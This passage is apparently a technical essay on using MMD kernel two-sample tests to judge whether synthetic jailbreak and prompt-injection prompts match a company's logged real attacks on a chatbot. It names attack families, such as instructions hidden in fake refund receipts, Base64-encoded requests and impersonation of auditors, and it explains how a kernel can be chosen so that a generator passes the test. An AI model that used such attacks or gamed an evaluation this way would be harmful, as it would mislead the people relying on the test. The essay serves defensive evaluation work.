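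A test can sometimes correct for this double use of the data. *Composite Goodness-of-fit Tests with Kernels* (Key, Gretton and colleagues, 2021) fits a model by minimising MMD and tests it on the same data, with a threshold that allows for the fitting. The theory covers families of models with a fixed set of parameters, under regularity conditions, but not a process in which engineers read the log and rewrite the generator's instructions until the output looks right.

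The simpler remedy is to set aside part of the log before anyone uses it for training, examples in the generator's instructions, or choosing between versions. A random split may not be enough, because attackers borrow from one another. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a benchmark of jailbreaks ordered by date, found that some prompts in one public collection were based on prompts in another, and identified them by comparing the first 150 characters. The company should keep related prompts on the same side of the split. It should also run the final test only once, because the reserved attacks become tuning data once someone revises the generator in response to the result. Splitting the log leaves fewer real attacks for the test, which reduces the test's power.

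As a further safeguard, researchers who train image generators on MMD judge the results by a different measure. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) scores its generator on a Wasserstein-type distance averaged over 14 image encoders, on the grounds that this is much harder to game than a score from a single encoder. Real images score 1 and the generator scores 1.30.

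### Copies of the reference prompts

A generator can also get a low MMD by repeating the logged attacks with a few words changed. If a paraphrase's embedding lies a tenth of a bandwidth from the original's, a Gaussian kernel gives the pair a similarity of 0.995, so the test treats the two prompts as nearly identical.

Reserving real attacks for the test gives only limited protection against copying, because the log is itself a sample of the attack traffic. A generator that replays the log is therefore already fairly close to that traffic. If the 500 logged attacks are independent and two random attacks have an average similarity of 0.6, the expected squared MMD between the replayed log and the traffic is only 0.0008.

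*Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2020) shows that the Fréchet Inception Distance, a common score for image generators on which lower is better, can favour memorisation. A trained generator scored 38.6 against unseen test images, while the memorised training set scored 5.63 against the same images. Gulrajani and colleagues conclude that a measure can penalise memorisation only if estimating it takes a large sample from the generator. Otherwise, a generator can score well by reproducing a modest number of real examples.

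This worry also has empirical support. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) analyses a competition with more than 11,000 submitted image generators and reports a strong correlation between memorising training images and scoring well on the most popular metrics.

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, tried a three-sample MMD test on training, held-out and generated data. Their generator added noise to its training points, and they could reduce the noise until the generator was simply copying those points. The MMD test gave similar results for the copying generator and a well-fitted one.

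Meehan and colleagues propose comparing distances to the nearest training example instead. For the company, this would mean measuring the distance from each synthetic prompt to the nearest logged attack used for tuning, and doing the same for each reserved real attack. If the generator doesn't copy, a synthetic prompt should be closer than a reserved attack about half the time. If it is closer much more often, the generator is probably copying. Meehan and colleagues make the comparison separately in different regions of the data, because a generator may copy some kinds of example and do badly on others, and the two errors can cancel out in an overall comparison. But this takes many held-out examples. With 50 test images per class, they could divide each class into only three regions.

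Copying can help in imbalanced learning because it restores the balance between the classes. Duplication came second to Cha and Kim's method on three of the four metrics. But if the company's 5,000 prompts are ten paraphrases of each logged attack, they contain no attack that the company hadn't already seen, and an attack success rate measured on them describes little beyond the log. The paraphrases may also reproduce text that the company wanted to keep private.

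### What the company can borrow

The company can use MMD as a target for training or reweighting, as long as it tests the result on other data. It can also borrow the idea of starting from plentiful data. Cha and Kim simulated a majority class of 2,000 examples and minority classes of 50 to 1,000, and their method outperformed other neural generators by the most when minority examples were scarcest. The company has few attacks but many harmless customer queries, which a language model could rewrite as attacks. The rewritten queries would probably keep the customers' vocabulary and tone, but the attack techniques would still have to come from the log or elsewhere.

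Other parts of the method depend on the kind of data. Cha and Kim's datasets are tables with 7 to 294 columns, and an altered row can be used directly as a training example. If the company moves a prompt's embedding towards the logged attacks, it gets a new vector, but it needs text to send to the chatbot.

The classes in those tables also don't change in response to the classifier, whereas attackers can change their prompts when a filter starts blocking them. Cha and Kim drew their training and test examples from the same fixed dataset, but the company has to train its filter on past attacks and use it against future ones.

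## How large a difference can the test miss?

Suppose the company's generator never writes one family of attacks, such as instructions hidden in fake refund receipts, but otherwise matches the attack traffic perfectly. Let P be the distribution of the attack traffic, Q that of the generator's output, F that of the missing family, and e the family's share of the traffic. Then

P = (1 − e)Q + eF

A mean embedding is an average, so the mean embedding of this mixture is the same mixture of the mean embeddings of Q and F. Subtracting the mean embedding of Q leaves e times the difference between those of F and Q. The length of that difference is the MMD, so

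MMD(P, Q) = e × MMD(F, Q)

The test statistic estimates the squared MMD, which is proportional to e². A family that makes up 1% of the traffic contributes one ten-thousandth of the squared distance between that family and the generator's output.

The square arises because the test compares pairs of prompts. If five of the 500 logged attacks belong to the family, they differ from the synthetic prompts as much as they differ from the other 495 logged attacks, and these two effects cancel in the formula. The signal comes mainly from pairs in which both attacks belong to the family, which make up only 10 of the 124,750 pairs of logged attacks.

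The same identity applies when a generator produces the family in the wrong proportion. Here e is the difference between the family's real and synthetic shares, such as the four-point gap in encoded prompts, and the distance is between the family and all other attacks.

### How many prompts the test needs

Whether the company can detect a signal of this size depends on the sampling noise. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling*, derive the exact variance of the unbiased estimate. If the two distributions are identical, it is approximately

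variance = 2c²(1/n + 1/m)²

for n real and m synthetic prompts. Here c is the root-mean-square value of the centred kernel, which is the similarity of two prompts minus each one's average similarity to the rest, plus the overall average.

For a rough calculation, assume that c is 0.1 and that the squared MMD between the missing family and the generator's output is 0.5. These values are arbitrary, but they are almost exactly the values in a simple case where the kernel is 1 for two prompts of the same type and 0 otherwise, the generator writes 100 equally common types, and the missing family consists of two types that the generator doesn't write.

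A test at the 0.05 level rejects when the estimate is about 1.64 standard deviations above zero. To do so 80% of the time, the true value has to be another 0.84 above that, or 2.49 standard deviations in all. With n prompts on each side, the standard deviation is 0.283/n, so

0.5e² = 2.49 × 0.283/n, or n ≈ 1.4/e²

| Family's share of traffic | Squared MMD | Prompts per side for 80% power | Real prompts for a 95% chance of including one from the family |
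|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005 | 140 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.00125 | 560 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.00005 | 14,000 | 299 |

The calculation assumes that the statistic is normally distributed and has the same noise as it would if the distributions were identical. Real differences between the distributions add some noise. In the example with 102 types, accounting for this extra noise raises the first requirement from 140 to about 170 and hardly changes the last.

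The assumed distances matter more. If the squared MMD between the family's embeddings and those of the synthetic prompts is 0.1 instead of 0.5, every figure in the third column is five times as large.

To find a family half as common, the company needs about four times as many prompts. This scaling with e² is better supported than the individual figures. According to *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026), the smallest MMD that the test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2023) proves a similar result directly for mixtures, but it assumes that the added component lies in a region the original distribution already covers.

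With its 500 logged attacks and 5,000 synthetic prompts, the company would detect a missing family that makes up 1% of its traffic about 7% of the time, compared with 5% for a test that rejected at random.

### Reading the log instead

The last column of the table assumes that someone can recognise the family. If a family makes up 1% of attacks, the chance that none of 299 independent attacks belongs to it is 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. For the company's 500 attacks, the chance of at least one example is over 99%. Kaur uses the same arithmetic to work out how many prompts a test needs before the absence of harmful output is informative.

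The labelled sample is so much smaller because one recognised example proves that the traffic contains the family, so the number of prompts needed grows in proportion to 1/e instead of 1/e². The company would also have to search the 5,000 synthetic prompts for the family, but that takes relatively little work.

*Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) reports a similar gap in experiments with small contaminating populations. The smallest share that MMD could detect fell with the square root of the sample size. When the contamination was fairly distinct, the smallest share that a supervised test could detect fell faster, almost in proportion to the sample size, but this test also used a labelled sample. MMD did better when the samples were small and the signal was faint.

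MMD also needs no categories, which is an advantage because an analyst who has never seen an instruction hidden in a receipt might file it under "billing question". A kernel test could in principle detect differences that nobody had thought to label, if they are common enough. For rare families of attacks, though, the company would do better to have two people read 500 attacks than to rely on the p-value.

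### Why more synthetic prompts hardly help

The company can generate another million synthetic prompts in an afternoon, but if the two samples start out the same size, this can at most halve the noise in the test. The standard deviation is proportional to 1/n + 1/m, where n is the number of real attacks and m is the number of synthetic prompts. This sum is 2/n when the samples are the same size and approaches 1/n as m grows. The remaining noise comes from the short log of real attacks.

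Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, prove the large-sample version of this result. They describe the gain as a factor of two in variance, but their theorem implies a factor of two in standard deviation, which is a factor of four in variance. They also show that samples of unequal size behave like equal samples whose size is the harmonic mean of the two sizes. For example, 500 real and 5,000 synthetic prompts behave like 909 of each.

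Under the same assumptions, 500 real attacks and 500 synthetic prompts would give 80% power to detect a missing family that makes up 5.3% of the traffic. The detectable share falls to 3.9% with 5,000 synthetic prompts and to 3.8% with infinitely many. To detect a family that makes up 1%, the company would need about 7,000 real attacks, even with unlimited synthetic prompts.

Halving the noise is still worthwhile when a test can almost detect a difference. Wei and colleagues compared CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, with a smaller collection made later to resemble it. They learned a kernel from part of the data and tested on the rest. The test had 67% power with equal numbers of images from both collections, and 99.9% with eight times as many from CIFAR-10. Part of the gain came from learning a better kernel, since using the extra images only for training also raised power,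 from 61% to 82%. The company should use all 5,000 synthetic prompts, but after that it should focus on finding more real attacks.

### Hundreds of dimensions

Embeddings commonly have several hundred to a few thousand dimensions. Gretton and colleagues found that the power of their test declined only slowly as they added dimensions. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argue that such experiments made the problem easier as the dimension grew. The experiments shifted the mean in every coordinate, so each added dimension brought new evidence of a difference.

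Reddi and colleagues propose comparing "fair" alternatives, for which the Kullback–Leibler divergence stays constant as the number of dimensions grows. This divergence measures how much evidence one observation provides, on average, for telling two distributions apart. In one of their examples, two Gaussian distributions differ by one standard deviation in the first coordinate and are identical in all others, so extra dimensions add only noise.

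For this example, they derive a formula for the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel. If the bandwidth is the square root of the number of dimensions, roughly what the median distance would give, the squared MMD is about 0.018 in 20 dimensions and 0.0005 in 768. This was the best bandwidth they found here, and with a much smaller one the squared MMD falls exponentially. The sampling noise also shrinks with more dimensions, but more slowly. By a rough calculation, the number of prompts needed grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so 768 dimensions would require about six times as many prompts as 20.

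This is compatible with the theorem of Gretton and colleagues, which bounds the error of the estimated MMD by an amount that doesn't depend on the dimension. Reddi and colleagues point out that estimating a quantity well is different from telling whether it is zero. An error of 0.001 is small next to a squared MMD of 0.018, but too large to tell that one of 0.0005 isn't zero.

High dimensions may also limit which differences a test can detect. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, study the energy distance, a close relative of MMD that uses ordinary distances between points. When the dimension is large compared with the sample, the energy distance detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. Two sets of prompts could have the same means and total variance but combine topics and techniques differently.

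However, the intrinsic dimension of text embeddings, roughly the number of directions in which they vary locally, can be much smaller than their number of dimensions. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, estimated it for 10,000 Wikipedia texts embedded with several models. The estimates ranged from about 11 to 81, for embeddings with up to 4,096 dimensions, and depended on both the model and the instruction given to it. For one model, the estimate was 16 with an instruction for clustering texts and 81 with one for search queries.

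Texts generated from a single original vary even less. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) reports an intrinsic dimension of 4 to 32 for 768-dimensional embeddings of variations written by two recent language models. Neither study measured attack prompts, but there is no obvious reason to expect embeddings of those prompts to have an intrinsic dimension in the hundreds.

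The power of a kernel test may depend on the intrinsic dimension of the data rather than the dimension of the embedding. In *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, Cheng and Xie (2021) prove that for data on a smooth, low-dimensional surface inside a larger space, like a sheet of paper in a room, power depends on the dimension of the surface and not on that of the space. The result still holds with a little noise around the surface, as long as the noise in each coordinate is small compared with the bandwidth divided by the square root of the full dimension. For an embedding with 768 dimensions, the noise must be less than about 1/28 of the bandwidth, up to a constant.

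An intrinsic dimension of 20 or 30 is still high, which limits how much this helps the company. Cheng and Xie measure the difference between two distributions by the squared gap between their densities, which includes fine local differences. Even for the smoothest densities their theorem covers, if this difference is halved, guaranteeing detection requires 8 times as many samples on a surface with 4 dimensions and 128 times as many on one with 20. These are worst-case guarantees, and a broad difference between two sets of prompts may be much easier to detect. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) points out that MMD also collects noise from every direction in the kernel's function space, even if the two distributions differ in only a few of them.

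### Templates, campaigns and repeat users

The sample sizes given so far assume independent prompts, but attackers resend near-copies, fill in templates and borrow from one another. Generators also produce repetitive prompts, and Kaur notes that public benchmarks are built from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families.

A standard correction from survey statistics is the design effect:

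design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of prompts in a cluster (no longer the number of synthetic prompts), and r is the correlation between prompts in the same cluster. Kaur gives the example of clusters of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, for which the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. If the company's 500 logged attacks came from 20 campaigns of 25 prompts each, with the same correlation, they would provide about as much information as 147 independent attacks.

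Kaur calls the correction a first-order heuristic even for simple counts of harmful outputs. For MMD, it is reasonable only if prompts in a campaign resemble each other about equally on every feature the kernel measures. If the prompts shared wording but varied in topic, for example, the effective sample size would differ from one feature to another. With that caveat, the correction raises the smallest missing family that the company could detect with 80% power from 3.9% of traffic to about 7%.

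Dependence also causes false alarms, even when it is much weaker than among one attacker's 100 near-copies. Suppose two random attacks have an average similarity of 0.6. A correlation of 0.1 raises the average between attacks in the same campaign to 0.64, which an analyst would hardly notice. With 20 campaigns of 25 attacks, about 4.8% of the pairs of logged attacks come from the same campaign, so the average similarity among logged attacks rises by 0.0019. The estimate of the squared MMD rises by the same amount, even if the generator is perfect.

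The shuffled statistics lack this excess, so the test uses a threshold of about 0.0005. Under these assumptions, it would reject a perfect generator more than nine times in ten. The campaigns would look the same to the test as a generator that omits a family making up about 6% of the traffic.

One remedy is to shuffle whole campaigns, so that all 25 prompts in a campaign share a label in every shuffle. The excess similarity then affects the shuffled statistics as well as the true one. *A Robust Nonparametric Framework for Detecting Repeated Spatial Patterns* (2025) uses this kind of block permutation with MMD on spatial data, where neighbouring observations resemble each other.

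The remedy works only if real and synthetic clusters are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. Twenty real campaigns of 25 prompts are not exchangeable with 5,000 unrelated synthetic prompts, because a shuffle would put single prompts where campaigns had been. The generator would have to produce campaigns too, say 200 of 25 prompts each. The null hypothesis also becomes stricter, because it now requires the prompts within a synthetic campaign to vary as much as those within a real one.

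Keeping one prompt from each campaign is simpler, but it would leave only 20 real prompts. The test would then have 80% power only if a missing family made up at least about a fifth of the traffic. This approach would also give a campaign of three prompts the same weight as one of three hundred. When attackers adapt each prompt to the chatbot's last reply, Kaur would count the whole campaign as one trial anyway.

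If the dependence is mainly temporal, *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) offers another method, which replaces the shuffles with random weights that change gradually along the sequence. Neighbouring observations therefore receive similar weights, which preserves the dependence. The method works for samples of unequal size, but its guarantee holds only for large samples in which the dependence fades quickly over time, a condition that a template would violate if it disappeared in March and returned in June.

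These methods all work only if the company can tell which prompts belong together. Account names and network addresses help, although a determined attacker will change both. The company can also group prompts by similar wording, but if the threshold is too loose, it will merge independent attackers who want the same thing.

### When the test detects too much

No generator reproduces attack traffic exactly, so with a characteristic kernel and enough data, the test will reject every generator, even one whose prompts differ only slightly from real attacks.

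The difference that triggers the rejection may be harmless. Suppose the generator writes slightly more polite prompts than real attackers do, which moves its embeddings by 0.17 standard deviations along one of 20 equally important directions. The formula of Reddi and colleagues gives a squared MMD of about 0.0005. The test would detect this shift with 80% power from about 1,400 prompts on each side. It would need about ten times as many to detect a missing attack family that makes up 1% of the traffic, and by then it would already be rejecting the generator for its politeness.

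The test measures differences between synthetic and real prompts only by how far they move the mean embedding, so a small shift in every prompt can count for more than a large gap in a few. Because the kernel has no information about harm, an extra "please" in every prompt can count for more than an unfamiliar way to extract customer records in a few. If politeness doesn't affect whether an attack succeeds, matching the politeness of real attacks will raise the p-value without making the company safer.

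With a million prompts per side, the test could detect a shift of less than a hundredth of a standard deviation in the same direction. But a missing attack family would have to make up about 0.12% of the traffic, or 1,200 of the million attacks, for the test to find it with 80% power. An analyst who could recognise the family would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example in a random sample of about 2,500 of those attacks.

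The same generator can pass the test with 500 logged attacks and fail it with 50,000. A company that only has to pass therefore has a reason to collect fewer real attacks.

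## How do the embedding and the kernel decide what counts as a difference?

An MMD test can detect that a generator adds "please" to every prompt only if the embedding model and kernel are sensitive to that difference. The company chooses both before the test. The embedding model discards some of the information in each prompt, and the kernel determines how much each remaining difference counts. The p-value is valid even if the company chooses poorly, so it isn't evidence that the test measured anything relevant.

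### What the embedding discards

A characteristic kernel's guarantee applies to the embeddings, not the texts, so the test cannot detect differences that the embedding model discards. This loss was tolerable in an experiment in *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026). With embeddings from a small Qwen3 model and a sample size of 1,500, the tests detected a difference between distributions of oncology notes about 83% of the time, with a false-alarm rate near 6%.

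Some losses are easy to predict. Many embedding models cut off text beyond a maximum length, so an instruction planted at the end of a long email may be missing from the test. "Uncased" models convert all letters to lower case, which corrupts Base64, an encoding that represents text as letters and digits and gives capital and small letters different meanings.

Sentence embeddings also lose information because developers usually train them to place texts with similar meanings close together, which shrinks differences in wording. That suits some kinds of monitoring. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses sentence embeddings to look for people trying to copy a language model by querying it. Each query looks plausible by itself, so the detector compares whole windows of traffic with harmless traffic. Attack prompts, however, may work because of their wording.

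*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that two-sample tests can give different results depending on how the data are represented, so the choice of embedding can change whether synthetic attacks appear to match real ones. The company can check an embedding with little effort before using it. It can reword 100 logged attacks or change their topic, encode the original and altered versions, and compare how far each change moves the vectors with the distance between two random attacks.

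### One request and three changes

*JailbreaksOverTime* treats a malicious prompt as an exploit joined to a payload. The payload is the harmful request, and the exploit is the trick meant to get the request past the model's restrictions. Synthetic prompts can have the wrong payloads, the wrong exploits, or the right ones in the wrong style.

Suppose every logged attack reads "Show me the last ten orders", and the company compares the log with three synthetic sets, each made up of copies of a single prompt. The squared MMD is then the similarity of the real prompt to itself, plus that of the synthetic prompt to itself, minus twice the similarity between the two. The table gives the result for three kernels, ignoring capital letters:

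| Synthetic prompt | What changed | Hamming kernel | Substring kernel | Label kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show me the last ten refunds | Topic | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Please show me the last ten orders | Style | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| The original request in Base64 | Trick | 12 | 22 | 2 |

The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two prompts have the same word, after padding the shorter one with blanks. The substring kernel counts the runs of consecutive words that the prompts share. The label kernel equals 1 if an analyst gave both prompts the same technique label (here "plain" or "encoded") and 0 otherwise. The figures can be compared only within a column.

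The Hamming kernel places the polite prompt even further from the original than the Base64 version, because "please" shifts every later word by one place. The substring kernel places it closest of the three, because the polite prompt contains the whole original. The label kernel detects only the encoding. It would also detect the topic if the analyst had labelled payloads, but it can't detect a technique that has no label.

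With a sentence embedding and a Gaussian kernel, the test would probably detect the change of topic but barely respond to the "please". The effect of Base64 is harder to predict. An embedding model that can't decode it might put all encoded prompts in one region regardless of their content, so the test would detect the encoding but not a wrong mix of requests among the encoded prompts.

### String kernels in practice

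*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used string kernels to check whether companies that sell access to open language models serve the model they advertise. A provider changes the distribution of the model's output if it adds a watermark, or if it stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save money.

Each test used 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages. The original model and an altered copy each generated an average of ten continuations per passage, giving 250 texts per side, each up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The kernel compared only continuations of the same passage. With the Hamming kernel, the median power against the altered copies was 77.4%.

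Other kernels did much worse on the same task. The table shows the power to detect three alterations of one model, Llama-3 8B, with ten continuations per passage:

| Kernel | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming, on tokens | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Hamming, on characters | 62% | 38% | 30% |
| Levenshtein, on tokens | 14% | 15% | 16% |
| Exact match, on tokens | 4% | 5% | 4% |

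The exact-match kernel, which scores 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, is characteristic, but 250 texts per side contain hardly any duplicates, so almost every pair scored 0. The Levenshtein kernel is e raised to minus the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. Ten edits reduce the score to 0.00005, which probably explains why this kernel did little better than exact matching.

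The Hamming kernel is not characteristic, because its mean embedding records only how often each word occurs at each position. Suppose half of the real attacks read "show passwords" and half "delete orders", while the generator writes "show orders" and "delete passwords" equally often. The Hamming MMD is zero, although the two sets share no prompts. This limitation may also have affected the experiments. When the altered copy used 16-bit weights, power was low and rose slowly with more data, whereas other tests eventually detected the change every time.

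Comparing characters is harder because there are about 1,000 positions instead of 50. Collecting 50 continuations per passage raised the power of the character comparison to at least 96% for all three alterations. Gao, Liang and Guestrin then tested 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 served something different from the published weights.

The company shouldn't expect the same power from 250 attack prompts. Comparing texts position by position makes sense for two continuations of one passage, because they often begin alike, but two unrelated attacks would match mostly by chance.

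### Choosing the bandwidth

If a Gaussian kernel's bandwidth is a fifth of the distance between two typical prompts, their similarity is 0.000004. Only near-copies have any noticeable similarity, so the test behaves much as it would with the exact-match kernel.

If the bandwidth h is very large, every pair scores close to 1, and the squared MMD is approximately

MMD² ≈ ‖average real embedding − average synthetic embedding‖² / h²

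The test then compares only the two averages. Increasing h further doesn't change the p-value, because it shrinks the observed and shuffled statistics by the same factor. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) proves a similar result for a faster version of the test. When two distributions differ only in their means, that test's power doesn't depend on the bandwidth once the bandwidth is at least of the order of the square root of the number of dimensions.

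Most analysts set the bandwidth to the median distance, which is called the median heuristic. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, call it a safe choice in many circumstances but find little theory to explain why. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) offers a partial explanation for differences in means, where the median distance is just about large enough to reach the range where the bandwidth stops mattering. But "the median heuristic" doesn't specify a unique kernel. Two prompts at the median distance score 0.61 under the formula used here, but 0.37 under the version without the 2 in the denominator, which *DUAL* (2025) uses. A report should therefore state the formula as well as the bandwidth.

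Chatterjee and Bhattacharya warn that the median heuristic performs poorly when the distributions differ at a scale far from the median distance. Suppose attacks cover ten equally common topics whose centres lie 10 units apart in the embedding. Real attackers use two techniques, so half of their prompts in each topic lie one unit to one side of the centre and half lie one unit to the other. The generator puts every prompt at its topic's centre. Since 90% of random pairs have different topics, the median distance is about 10. At that bandwidth, the squared MMD is 0.00005, and the test would need about 17,000 prompts on each side for 80% power. At a bandwidth of 1, the squared MMD is 0.036, and about 50 prompts on each side would be enough. But real embeddings also vary in many other directions, so a bandwidth that small could easily leave every pair with a score near zero.

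The heuristic can also miss a difference in variety. In *Generalized kernel two-sample tests*, Song and Chen (2020) simulated two groups of 50 points in 50 dimensions. The test had 91.2% power when only the means differed, but only 7.1%, barely above the false-alarm rate, when the means were equal and one group had 10% more variance. In high dimensions, points from the more spread-out group tend to be closer to the compact group than to one another. The average similarity within one group therefore rises while the average within the other falls, and the two changes nearly cancel in the MMD.

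A repetitive generator may differ from real attackers mainly in how little its prompts vary. The standard kernel test can miss this difference, because a rise in average similarity within one group can cancel a fall within the other. Song and Chen's alternative test avoids the cancellation by measuring how far each average deviates from its expected value when the group labels are shuffled. The company has already computed both averages and could at least report them separately.

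### How MMD tests came to detect adversarial images

A badly chosen kernel can make a test miss a real difference, as happened with adversarial images, whose pixels an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed that an MMD test usually failed to distinguish these images from ordinary ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) reproduced the failure in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* and traced it to three causes: a Gaussian kernel that compared raw pixels, an unoptimised bandwidth, and adversarial images that were not independent of one another.

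They replaced the Gaussian kernel with a deep kernel, which compares items by the features a neural network computes from them:

k(a, b) = [(1 − ε) s(a, b) + ε] q(a, b)

Here s is a Gaussian kernel on features from the second-to-last layer of an image classifier, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the images themselves. The small constant ε keeps the whole kernel characteristic. They tuned ε and the two bandwidths to maximise the estimated squared MMD divided by its estimated standard deviation, which largely determines the test's power in large samples. They tuned on 500 ordinary and 500 suspect images and tested on others.

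When an attacker made several adversarial images from one photograph, the ordinary test with a tuned kernel gave too many false alarms. Replacing the shuffles with the random weights of the wild bootstrap brought the false alarm rate back to about 5%. The complete test had the highest power of the tests compared against six kinds of attack. It took 12.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.2 seconds for the plain Gaussian test.

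Some features were too sensitive. Two tests built on features that react to any small disturbance rejected ordinary images far more than 5% of the time. The classifier's features worked because the attacks were designed to change what the classifier computes, and they still worked when the attacker had targeted a different classifier. The nearest equivalent for the company would be its chatbot's internal activations for each prompt, but results on altered photographs can't show that those activations would separate real attacks from synthetic ones.

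Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *USAD* that the deep-kernel test still needs large batches. With only ten adversarial images, it detected the attack 29% of the time. A much simpler statistic, which compares the spread of the two sets' features, detected it every time. When only 10 of 50 images were adversarial, the deep-kernel test detected the attack 5% of the time and the simpler statistic 78%. Like Song and Chen, Zhou and colleagues conclude that MMD is poor at detecting differences in spread.

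But an attacker who knows the statistic can adapt to it. When the attack also minimised the difference in spread, that statistic's power with ten images fell from 100% to 19%. Combining it with a second statistic, which measures how much adding random noise to an image changes its features, kept the power at 82%. A generator trained to pass a particular test could exploit the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues also caution that their test rejects whenever the features it measures change, so a harmless change can trigger a rejection.

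### Letting the data choose the kernel

If the company doesn't know which differences to expect, it can learn a kernel from part of its data and test on the rest. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which maximises the same ratio of squared MMD to standard deviation on the training split. With too few training examples, the estimated ratio is unreliable and the kernel overfits, picking up accidental differences that don't recur in the test data.

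If a company with 500 real attacks used half of each set to learn the kernel, the smallest missing family it could detect with 80% power would rise from 3.9% of traffic to about 5.5%. The learned kernel would have to double the signal-to-noise ratio to make up for the lost data.

A sequential test avoids a single split of the data. It processes prompts in order and can use any kernel for the next prompt, as long as that kernel is chosen using only earlier prompts. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) selects the bandwidth this way, so nearly every observation is used first in the test and then to choose the bandwidth. However, the early choices are based on very little data.

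A test can also use several kernels at once, without setting any data aside. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya compute the squared MMD under each kernel and combine the results in a Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the noise in each estimate and the correlations between estimates. Two bandwidths that almost always give similar results therefore count for little more than one. In their simulations, the combined test outperformed single-kernel tests for many kinds of difference.

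MMDAgg runs a test for each kernel and rejects if any test passes a threshold set to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. MMD-FUSE combines the kernels' results into one statistic, a smoothed maximum, and calibrates it by shuffling. *DUAL* learns a set of kernels that respond to different things, and its experiments show that such methods lose power when the initial kernels are random.

In Zhou and colleagues' tests on batches of ten adversarial images, MMDAgg had 34% power, MMD-FUSE 52% and *DUAL*'s method 75%. The order of the first two is uncertain, because it differs at 50 images between two of the paper's experiments with the same settings.

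Combining kernels takes more computing time because most methods compare every pair of prompts under every kernel. To reduce this time, Chatterjee and Ramdas extend their shuffle-free test to several kernels. They find that combinations can increase power considerably, but that the field needs a more principled way to choose the kernels. Zhou and colleagues tried adding MMD to their two statistics and report that extra statistics don't necessarily improve power in small samples.

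### Trying kernels until one gives the wanted answer

Each of these methods accounts for the kernel search when calculating its threshold, but an analyst who tries kernels one after another and reports the best result does not. With 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Results for different kernels on the same prompts are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

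It is even easier for a company to choose a kernel that makes its synthetic prompts pass. With a kernel that scores every pair alike, such as Ni and Huo's, any two sets pass with a p-value of 1. A Gaussian kernel with a very small bandwidth has almost the same effect but looks ordinary. The significance level limits only false alarms, so the procedure doesn't penalise a company for searching for a kernel that misses differences.

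Learning the kernel on separate data, or repeating the whole search within every shuffle, would control false alarms, but neither prevents someone from choosing a kernel because it detects nothing. To guard against that, the company has to record the embedding, kernel and bandwidth before anyone sees a result, and explain which differences they are meant to detect.

### Should style count as a difference?

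*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares kernels in a setting where the right answer was known. Like Gao, Liang and Guestrin, they tested whether a provider serves the model it advertises, but they looked at which of several equivalent tools the model chooses for a task, such as one of three calendar services. Their kernel equals 1 if two responses to the same task use the same tool, and 0 otherwise.

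In one experiment, five models kept the same weights, and only the hidden instructions that a provider might add were changed. The changes ranged from a single space to a customer-service message of about 50 tokens. Across 15 comparisons, the Hamming test on the models' text wrongly reported a different model ten times, a test on embeddings of the text did so three times, and the tool-choice test did so once. With so few comparisons, three and one are hardly distinguishable, but ten is clearly worse. The tool-choice test was still sensitive enough to distinguish all 630 pairs of different models, as was the Hamming test.

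The Hamming test correctly detected that the text was different. Its ten rejections were errors only because Wang and colleagues wanted to know about the model, not its wording. Similarly, a test with a kernel that is sensitive to style will reject the overly polite generator, even if its prompts would be good for testing the chatbot.

With attack prompts, though, style can't always be separated from technique, so a kernel that ignores style may miss what makes an attack work. An email that pretends to come from the company's auditors may work only because it sounds like an auditor. If the company's label kernel has a category for impersonation, it would treat a clumsy imitation and a convincing one as the same, and the test could pass a generator that produces only clumsy ones.

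*Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (2026) suggests a compromise, which is to add a small multiple ε of a Gaussian kernel to a kernel that targets one aspect of the data. For the company, this would give

MMD² = MMD²(labels) + ε × MMD²(embeddings)

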